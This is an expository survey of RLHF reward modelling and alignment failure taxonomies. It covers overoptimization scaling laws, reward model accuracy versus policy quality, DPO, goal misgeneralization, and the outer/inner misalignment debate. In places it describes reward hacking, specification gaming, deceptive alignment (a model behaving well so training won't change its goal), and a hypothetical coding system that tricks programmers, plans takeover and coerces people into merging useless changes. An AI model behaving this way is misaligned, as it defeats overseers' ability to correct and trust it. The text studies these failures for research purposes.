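The loss used to train reward models depends on how much higher the good response scores than the bad one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.02 implies that raters would choose the good response 50.5% of the time, and a gap of 1 implies 73%. If raters chose the good response, the losses are 0.68 and 0.31. Accuracy is the same in both cases because it depends only on which score is higher.

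Multiplying the narrow scores by 50 would make the two reward models equivalent, and developers routinely normalize rewards. But normalization is less effective when there are many possible responses. On a fixed scale from −1 to 1, a reward model might give −1 to gibberish that the policy almost never writes, and between 0.49 and 0.51 to everything it usually writes. The scores would cover most of the scale but give the policy almost no guidance.

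### Measuring overoptimization

The best-known measurements of the gap between a proxy and its target predate the use of the term "objective mismatch" in RLHF. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and kept 10% of these for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

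They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy stays the same, writes *n* responses, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score *R* with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

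Here β is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient. In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β how quickly they erode. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and its height there is β*d*.

In reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant as the reward model grew, while β shrank smoothly. To take invented values, if α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger reward model thus lets developers train longer before quality declines, and the policy also ends up better.

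Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. For reinforcement learning, they also derived how much fresh comparisons should help. If developers cover the same total distance in *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gold score should increase by β*d* log *k*. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers had not tested.

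A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. It acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

This design uses the gold model as both rater and evaluator, so the training labels can't conflict with the final judgements. The measured gap therefore comes entirely from imperfect learning of the labels and from optimization against the proxy. Real developers face both of these problems, as well as any difference between what raters choose and what users want.

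### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

The link between reward model and policy has received the most direct tests. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a synthetic experiment that found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and the strength of the correlation depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models on the first version of the RewardBench benchmark, a higher score went with a lower result after RLHF.

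Chen, Zhu and colleagues went further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) and concluded that moderately accurate reward models produce the best policies. They used three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, and a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They stopped training reward models at different points to get a range of accuracies for relevance, factuality and completeness. For all three qualities, the best policies came from reward models in the middle of the range. The researchers attribute this to overfitting by the most accurate reward models.

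This is weak evidence for a paradox. The most accurate reward models reached only 69% for relevance, 70% for completeness and 77% for factuality. Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies with three other reward models, which were 69.6%, 70.9% and 77.8% accurate, barely better than the best models under test. A policy that scored worse might have exploited its reward model, or it might have improved in ways that the evaluating models scored incorrectly. Because accuracy varied with the amount of training, the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from other effects of longer training. The researchers also note that they used one dataset and one reward model architecture.

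In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that does not require accuracy to be harmful. It is based on reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt and their mean. In the earlier example, the variance is 0.0001 for the reward model with narrow scores and 0.25 for the other. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. All else equal, the narrow scores raise this lower limit about fourteenfold.

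Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be extremely slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast if it gives a high score to one good response. Reward variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to the responses one policy tends to write but similar scores to those of another. As a result, no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

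To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different proportions of on-policy pairs, meaning pairs of responses written by the policy they were about to train. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the ground truth scores without changing their order. They then trained a policy with each of these six models and with the ground truth itself, starting each time from Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

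| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

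After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in ground truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed ground truth than with the less accurate reward models. For roughly the first two passes, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the ground truth.

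The negative correlation is partly a product of the design, because it excludes the ground truth but includes the compressed ground truth, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance of the six reward models covered. Accuracy was still useful, since a measure that averaged it with variance had a correlation of 0.94 with improvement, higher than either alone. In longer training with imperfect reward models, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a separate experiment with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the ground truth reward did not rise accordingly.

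### Errors that help

A 2026 analysis complicates the relation between accuracy and policy quality still further. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors in the reward can speed up learning. In the simplest version of their model, training raises a response's logit, the number that determines its probability, at a rate equal to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

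where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A mediocre response can therefore gain faster than an excellent one if the policy already writes it more often.

Suppose the best response earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all the others earn −1, as in one of Shang and colleagues' experiments, and that their starting probabilities are 1%, 20% and 79%. The average reward is −0.62, so the best response gains at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284. The policy moves towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the policy moves towards the best response from the start. An accuracy test would count this as an error because the reward model fails to rank the mediocre response above the bad ones.

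Other errors, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes, make little difference. Shang and colleagues used these results to design a modified accuracy measure. It doesn't count a ranking error if every rejected response still scores below the policy's average, since the policy usually doesn't shift toward such responses.

They then trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 different reward models, repeating each combination three times. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. The modified measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but both measures' correlations with improvement stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Results were similar when a GPT model judged the responses instead, so the findings are less likely to depend on ArmoRM.

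Verifiable rewards can produce the same problem. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy two instructions at once, each checked by a program. If one instruction was much easier for the model at first, giving half the reward for each could leave the model stuck satisfying only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both sometimes solved this. Partial credit worked well when the two instructions were about equally easy, so the better reward depended on the starting policy.

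*R-Align* (2026) shows that two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can produce very different policies. The paper compares two generative reward models, which give their assessments in words, by using each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as its reward model kept improving in tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the policy trained with a larger reward model, RRM-32B, collapsed. A developer watching only the benchmark and the reward curve would have had no reason to prefer either run. Because the comparison covers only one pair of reward models, it shows that such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

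### When a better reward model does help

The evidence looks very different when the reward model only selects among finished responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on which a reward model usually has to find the one correct response out of four. They tested 113 reward models, then had each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on those tests was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) likewise found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark were better at selecting solutions to coding and mathematics problems.

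Best-of-*n* sampling depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, so the narrow scores in the earlier example (0.51 and 0.49) select the same response as the wide ones (1 and 0). Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this kind of sampling. Policy training also depends on the distances between scores and on which responses the policy tends to write.

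Malik and colleagues also used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce weaker policies, so a low score was a rough sign of a poor reward model. But reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced similarly good policies, provided they were compatible with the policy being trained. These policies roughly matched a model trained with DPO on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3, and the best one surpassed it.

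The correlation in this middle range could be low even without a mismatch. If every adequate reward model brings the policy close to the same maximum performance, outcomes vary too little for accuracy to predict them. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, whereas Razin and colleagues measured how much policies improved within a fixed amount of training. A reward model that improves the policy slowly would therefore look worse in Razin and colleagues' experiment than in this one.

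Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, even though both descended from the same Llama model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models then often failed to improve the policy at all, and changing the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to build their own reward model from a leading model's recipe instead of downloading the finished model.

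Here sorting by links has an advantage over sorting by stage, because the fault is in the pairing of reward model and policy. Calling either one defective would be misleading, since these reward models were good at selecting responses and the policy improved normally under other reward models.

Gao and colleagues provide further evidence in favour of better reward models. More training data and more parameters both raised the gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed little better than chance. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size. That is compatible with the later results on accuracy, because loss, unlike accuracy, depends on the gaps between scores. Together, the experiments justify trying to improve reward models, but not choosing one for policy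 training by its benchmark rank alone.

### What DPO changes

DPO removes the separate reward model and so changes the links themselves. It starts from the earlier formula for the ideal trained policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, *c*(*x*) cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can then train the policy directly on preference pairs with the usual reward model loss. The reward is implicit in how far the policy has moved. At a β of 0.1, a response that has become four times as likely has an implied reward of 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, plus the constant.

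Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the mismatch between reward model and policy, since the policy is by construction optimal for the reward it implies. Lambert and Calandra agree that DPO reduces this mismatch, but add that combining the reward model and policy makes it harder to study either alone. In principle, developers can still extract the implied reward and test it like any other reward model.

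The implied reward can rank two responses correctly even when the policy writes the worse one more often. Suppose the starting model writes the bad response ten times as often as the good one, and DPO reduces this to five times. Because the good response has gained relative to the bad one, its implied reward is higher by 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, when DPO's β is 0.1. An accuracy test therefore counts the pair as correct, although the policy still writes the bad response five times as often as the good one.

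The links to the preference data and to evaluation remain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure response quality. It found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model, even though there was no separate proxy reward model to exploit. Correcting for length did not prevent this and may have made it worse.

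DPO is harder to fit into the stage taxonomy because it removes an entire component, the reward model. The problems listed under that component remain, and developers have to reassign them to the data, the loss function or the policy. For example, a single implied reward function is no better at representing a diverse society, and it can still learn an incidental feature of correctly labelled pairs. A problem belongs to the policy stage if the policy can fail even when the reward is accurate, but in DPO changing the policy also changes the implied reward. Sorting by links loses only one category, because it needs only measures to compare.

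### When every measure agrees

Comparing measures across the links reveals a problem only if two of them disagree. Imagine 1,000 questions, 300 of which have a wrong answer that sounds more convincing than the right one. Raters always choose the more convincing answer, the reward model learns to predict their choices perfectly, and the policy learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Similar people then approve all 1,000 of the finished model's answers. Every correlation is as high as possible, but 30% of the answers are wrong. Raters who reward flattery could create the same false agreement.

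The stage taxonomy includes this problem under human feedback, where it lists evaluators who can be misled. In the taxonomy of links, the problem appears as a mismatch with evaluation, but only after someone adds a test that does not depend on the same kind of judgement, such as an answer key. Whether a problem exists under this taxonomy therefore depends partly on which tests the developers chose.

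Much of the experimental evidence does not address whether labels match what people want. Gao et al. distinguish this problem from a reward model's failure to match its labels, but their experiment covers only the latter. Razin et al. and Shang et al. also use a reward model as the ground truth. Their results show how well policies satisfy that model, which may share errors with the reward models being tested.

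Ulurmak and Kurban treat benchmark scores and training rewards as proxies with the same problem, in which optimization or selection exposes the difference between the proxy and an independently measured target. They cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to reveal much about differences in ability. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If the training reward rises while the score on a saturated benchmark stays flat, the policy may have stopped improving, or the benchmark may no longer be able to detect improvement.

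For chatbots, a precise independent target may not exist. Lambert and Calandra acknowledge that the mismatches in RLHF could stem from the lack of any formal objective for human preferences. A cartpole controller either keeps the pole upright or doesn't, but people can disagree about what a good answer is without any of them being wrong. Lambert and Calandra still think the existing objective has worked well enough in products such as ChatGPT to deserve study and heavy investment.

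## Sorting by type of failure: wrong objective or wrongly learned goal

A gap between two measures shows that training went wrong, but not what the model learned. Suppose a chatbot earns high rewards throughout training and then behaves badly after release. Researchers call the problem outer misalignment if the reward was a poor guide to what the developers wanted, and inner misalignment if the reward was a good guide but the model learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training. The terms apply to any trained system, with or without RLHF.

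### Models that are themselves optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) begins by distinguishing what someone optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs and can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

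Gradient descent is an optimizer. It adjusts a neural network's parameters during training to improve performance on the base objective, such as expected reward. The trained network might be an optimizer too, for instance if it predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (they take "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and call its goal the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective directly, but the mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to produce good performance in training.

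Outer alignment is then the problem of closing the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. As an example, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reaches a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reaches something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

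The programmers reward the agent according to *O*_base, but in these mazes *O*_alt gives the same value every time. If later mazes have blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that learned *O*_alt will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the reward was correct.

A network that isn't an optimizer has no mesa-objective, so this definition of inner alignment doesn't apply to it. Hubinger and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers might avoid the inner alignment problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising. They also assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, though they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The definition is hard to apply to chatbots, because a developer would have to know that the network conducts a search, and what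 it searches for, before calling any fault an inner alignment failure.

### Correct rewards, wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two types of failure without assuming anything about the network's internal workings. In specification gaming, the feedback is flawed, so the behaviour that scores best is undesirable. In goal misgeneralization, the training feedback is correct, but the model behaves in new situations as though it were pursuing an unintended goal.

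The standard example of a wrongly learned goal is an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the reward comes from collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the end and reaching the coin earned the same reward. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) recount in *AI Alignment* that when researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end and neglected it. By contrast, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. This is specification gaming, because the points were a poor measure of racing well.

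Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of what a model is capable of and which goal its behaviour is consistent with. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a different prompt or a small amount of extra training, can make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it does the task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. The model doesn't need to represent a goal internally or have anything like a desire.

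These conditions exclude ordinary breakdowns. In one three-dimensional game, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and an expert bot often showed it the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot competently and kept collecting penalties. It scored well below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

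An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data distinguish that goal from the right one. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent earns points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no points. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, so it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, solved the problem. More varied training also solved the CoinRun problem.

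A few unusual training cases may not be enough to keep an agent from learning the wrong goal. If the coin were somewhere other than the end of the level in 10 of 1,000 levels, an agent that always ran to the end and missed those coins would still collect 99% of the available reward.

### Where RLHF's problems fall

In RLHF, the base objective is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. If this objective differs from what people want, the failure counts as a wrong objective, whichever stage of RLHF caused the difference.

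| Problem | Stage | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators prefer a convincing wrong answer | Human feedback | Wrong objective |
| Comparisons don't record how much better an option is | Human feedback | Wrong objective |
| The reward model treats length as a sign of quality | Reward model | Wrong objective |
| One reward function can't represent people who disagree | Reward model | Wrong objective |
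| The reward model overrates responses unlike its training data | Joint training | Wrong objective |
| Despite correct rewards, the policy learns a goal that fits only the training prompts | Policy | Wrongly learned goal |
| The policy produces nonsense on unfamiliar prompts | Policy | Neither, if no goal fits its behaviour |

Casper and colleagues list 15 problems under human feedback and the reward model. These concern how the reward comes to differ from what people want, or how hard the difference is to detect. Sorting by type of failure puts nearly all of them in one category, wrong objective. Someone who knows only that the objective was wrong can't tell whether to retrain the evaluators, change the question they answer or replace the loss function. Sorting by stage is much more helpful for that decision.

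Reward models also complicate the division because they are themselves trained. Suppose evaluators label every comparison correctly, but the reward model learns to favour confidence instead of correctness. The reward model has generalized badly from correct feedback, and the policy is then trained on a wrong objective. The same error fits both categories, so anyone classifying it has to say which system they mean.

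The KL penalty raises a similar difficulty because it is part of the training objective. A policy that retains some of the pretrained model's bias may be following that objective perfectly. Under the 2019 definitions, this would be an outer alignment failure, even though it looks like a failure to learn.

### How surveys use the pair

Shen, Jin and colleagues organize their 2023 survey, *Large Language Model Alignment*, around outer alignment, inner alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). They place RLHF under outer alignment because it uses human preferences to specify what a model should do. In their view, earlier reviews of language models concentrated on outer alignment and often overlooked the other two.

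They take three kinds of inner failure from Hubinger and colleagues:

- In proxy alignment, the model pursues a stand-in for the base objective, as the maze agent does with red objects. This includes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as the base objective requires so that training won't change its own goal.
- In approximate alignment, the model's objective is roughly right but contains errors, because the network can't represent the base objective exactly.
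- In suboptimality alignment, the model has a wrong objective but behaves well because of some limitation, such as too little computing power.

Suboptimality alignment can make an improvement in ability dangerous. If a model pursues users' approval but can't predict which mistakes they will overlook, accurate answers may be its best way to win it. A more capable version that could predict those mistakes would have less reason to be accurate, even with the same goal.

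Shen and colleagues don't apply the distinction between outer and inner alignment consistently. They discuss specification gaming as an outer alignment problem, but their first illustration of inner misalignment is a game-playing system that satisfies its objective through a loophole that violates the spirit of the game. That is specification gaming by Shah and colleagues' definitions. Shen and colleagues also warn against a strict dichotomy and say that a failure of either kind could trigger the other, a possibility that researchers have since tested in training experiments. Most of the inner alignment experiments they describe were still proposals. One was to build an environment in which several simple goals explain the reward equally well and then test which goal an agent had learned, which is close to what happened with CoinRun.

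Ji and colleagues use reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as their main categories of failure. They treat reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. For models trained on human feedback, they trace misalignment to the limits of the feedback and of reward modelling. They concede that reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart.

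Their survey arranges research differently, as a cycle with four parts. The two training parts are learning from feedback, which concerns how to judge a given input and behaviour, and learning under distribution shift, which concerns whether good behaviour persists when the inputs change. The other two are assurance, which covers testing and inspecting models, and governance, which covers rules for developing and using them. Developers use what they learn from assurance and governance to update the requirements for the next round of training.

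Ji and colleagues say that learning from feedback roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment. They changed the terms because critics had complained that people disagreed about what "inner" and "outer" meant, and because they wanted each category to match a kind of practical work. Their cycle also includes evaluation, which the stage taxonomy lacks. But the cycle sorts research by the problem it addresses, so a developer can't use it to identify which kind of failure has occurred in a particular model.

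Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) keeps the simpler division and names specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as two sources of misalignment.

### When correct feedback is not enough

A team that worries only about wrong objectives will check its labels, its reward model and its loss function. None of these checks would detect goal misgeneralization. To find that, the team also has to ask which goals fit its training data equally well, and whether users will create situations in which those goals lead to different behaviour.

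Wrongly learned goals can also arise in systems with no human raters or reward model. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates a sum such as *j* + *o* − 6 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example contained two unknowns. The model handled sums with one or three, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Its behaviour was consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering. Verifiable rewards don't rule out this problem, because two different goals can produce the same training answers even if a program checks every answer correctly.

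The remedies for a wrongly learned goal differ from those for a wrong objective. Developers can add more varied situations to training, though they have to anticipate which ones matter. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training. Developers could also keep several models that fit the training data equally well and have the system defer to people when the models disagree, but a system that required unanimity might defer too often to be useful. Interpretability might reveal whether a model produces good answers for good reasons.

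It is unclear how often goal misgeneralization affects chatbots. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 also noted that there was little evidence of it in general-purpose AI systems.

The only RLHF case in Shah and colleagues' paper could be either a wrong objective or a wrongly learned goal. InstructGPT gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. It may have learned the wrong goal because the training prompts contained few harmful questions, and "give an informative answer" fitted the rest just as well as the intended goal. But OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might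 have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was wrong.

An InstructGPT researcher told Shah and colleagues that, at a guess, labellers had disagreed about harmful answers. If they had split evenly between a harmful answer and a refusal, the reward would have favoured neither, and the policy's behaviour would have depended on what it had learned from other prompts. Half of the labels would be wrong, but the harmful behaviour would come from how the policy generalized from those other prompts. Even someone with all the training data might not be able to tell which type of failure this was.

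### A quiz about pull requests

Rohin Shah, a lead author on the goal misgeneralization work, later argued against classifying failures as "outer" or "inner". His *Categorizing Failures as "Outer" or "Inner" Misalignment Is Often Confused* (2023) describes a quiz he gave to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. The quiz concerned an AI system that writes pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) and receives a reward when a programmer merges one. During training, the programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful. After release, the system forces people to spend their days merging changes that only add useless print statements.

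Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. Almost everyone chose inner misalignment for a longer version, in which the system had noticed that it was in training and wrote useful code to trick people while it planned to take over. But the longer version only adds details to the shorter one, so if the longer version is clearly inner, the shorter one should be inner or ambiguous. Shah suspects that people say "outer" when a story is about the training process and "inner" when it describes the model's reasoning, although most failures involve both. He notes that respondents changed their minds quickly in discussion, and he is less confident that researchers remain confused when they have time to think.

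He then tests three ways to make the terms precise. One compares the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes its behaviour. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment. But it is hard to say what the design objective was. If it was how well a programmer judges the code to work, the system failed to learn it, but the system learned it very well if it was the probability that a programmer merges the code, because coerced programmers merge everything.

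Whether a failure counts as a wrong objective or a wrongly learned goal depends on what reward the system would have received in situations that never arose in training. With RLHF, developers can give the reward model any response and read the score. One commenter on Shah's post made this point about reward functions in general, but added that a score not used in training had no effect on the finished model. It is therefore an odd basis for classifying the model's failure, and Shah agreed.

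Another definition depends only on the feedback given on the actual training data. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if it was good but the model still behaved badly in new situations. Shah finds this practical because developers can respond to an outer failure by changing the feedback and to an inner one by diversifying the data. They still need a definition of good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good output, both versions of the quiz describe inner misalignment. If it means rewarding good output only when the model produced it for good reasons, the longer version becomes outer misalignment, because programmers rewarded code that the system wrote to deceive them. RLHF evaluators normally see only the response, so under the stricter standard their feedback would be bad because of something they couldn't observe.

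Evaluators often disagree, so almost any real feedback dataset contains some labels that somebody would call wrong. The definition sets no threshold for how many such labels make a failure outer rather than inner.

*Outer vs Inner Misalignment* proposes sorting such cases by their main cause. Failures due mainly to incorrect rewards are outer, and those due mainly to inductive biases (the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some patterns more easily than others) are inner. Shah considers this an improvement but hard to make precise, because a failure often has no single root cause. Suppose 5% of labels reward confident falsehoods, and the trained model then bluffs whenever it is unsure. It might never have learned to bluff without those labels, but a model that generalized differently might have ignored them.

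Shah concludes that a few cases, such as CoastRunners and CoinRun, are clear, but many others aren't. He would keep the underlying ideas for planning: decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, then search for new situations in which the system would act badly and fix those failures. Even there, he would rather talk about feedback quality and data distribution than use the terms "outer" and "inner".

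Some researchers still defend the terms. One person replied to his post, arguing that they are meaningful whenever rewards depend only on external behaviour. By that standard both versions of the quiz are inner misalignment, since training never rewarded the system for doing something the programmers didn't want. Shah accepted this as a consistent definition but doubted that it was useful for complicated mixtures. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends that people state beforehand which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. For instance, a chatbot company could decide that its labellers must cover requests for illegal advice, and that training must extend their judgements to new wordings. Its own diagnoses would then be consistent, though another company could divide the work differently and give the same fault the opposite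 label.

### Is there a separate inner problem?

A more radical objection is that inner misalignment adds nothing to the list of causes. Suppose the training objective covers every situation a model will meet. Bad behaviour then either earns a high reward, which means the objective is wrong, or earns a low reward, which means training has failed to find the best policy. On this view, an optimizer inside the network matters only as one possible reason why training failed.

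Critics answered that developers can never train on every situation. If the objective includes the choice of training situations, any failure in an unforeseen situation becomes an outer failure. The label "inner" would then no longer apply to the problem it was meant for, in which a model does well in training and competently pursues something else afterwards. In response, defenders of the objection were willing to treat robustness as a separate requirement, meaning that policies that do well in training must also do well after release.

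A related proposal replaces the pair with reward specification and adequate policy learning. In simplified form, let *R* be the reward and *D* the situations the model will meet after release. The score of a policy π is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[R(s, \pi(s))\big]$$

Reward specification means choosing *J* so that any policy with a nearly maximal score is acceptable. Adequate policy learning means finding a policy whose score is within some small amount ε of the maximum:

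$$J(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \varepsilon$$

If each level has one coin worth 1, and the coin is at the end in 90% of the levels after release, an agent that always runs to the end and misses the other coins averages 0.9 per level, while an agent that finds every coin averages 1. The first agent's shortfall of 0.1 is a failure of policy learning, even if it scored perfectly in training. Classifying the failure this way doesn't require deciding whether the agent is an optimizer or what its goal is.

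The proposal also counts incompetence as a failure of policy learning. The sphere-visiting agent that got stuck and the one that followed the wrong bot would both fall short, the second by more. Measuring the shortfall is useful for someone who wants a guarantee about performance, but it leaves out information needed to fix the agents. The agent that got stuck needs to cope with an inverted view, while the other needs practice with unreliable partners.

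The division works only if *R* has a definite value in every situation. A commenter on Shah's post applied the division to the pull requests and found two readings. The intended score could have been programmers' judgement under normal circumstances, in which case training sampled too few situations. The score could also have been the physical event of someone clicking "merge", which the system optimized successfully. The commenter leaned towards the second, which makes the failure one of reward specification, and thought the division useful only when a program defines the objective clearly.

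RLHF meets this condition only in part. A reward model scores every response, so developers can estimate how far a policy falls short of the highest score available, but they can't measure in the same way how far it falls short of what people want. A policy could pass the test for adequate policy learning by exploiting every error in the reward model. Under the proposal, that failure would correctly count as one of reward specification, the same broad category as errors by evaluators.

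### Does the reward have to express the goal?

In *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2022), Alex Turner objects to a common strategy that the division encourages: capture what people want very precisely in a loss function, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing that function. He argues that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

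Turner's main argument concerns a system that succeeds at the last step. Suppose designers want diamonds and build an AI that cares about how highly an evaluator rates its plans for making them. If some plan would get a higher rating by fooling the evaluator, the AI has a reason to look for it. The designers then need an evaluator with no exploitable errors, which Turner thinks they can't build for real tasks. He would prefer training that leads the AI to care about diamonds directly.

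On this view, a loss function is a tool for shaping a network and doesn't have to describe the trained network. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Turner also points out that the brain's reward system helped produce values such as loyalty to friends, yet people who risk their lives for friends aren't trying to maximize their own reward signals. If that counts as inner misalignment, he argues, then human values came from inner misalignment.

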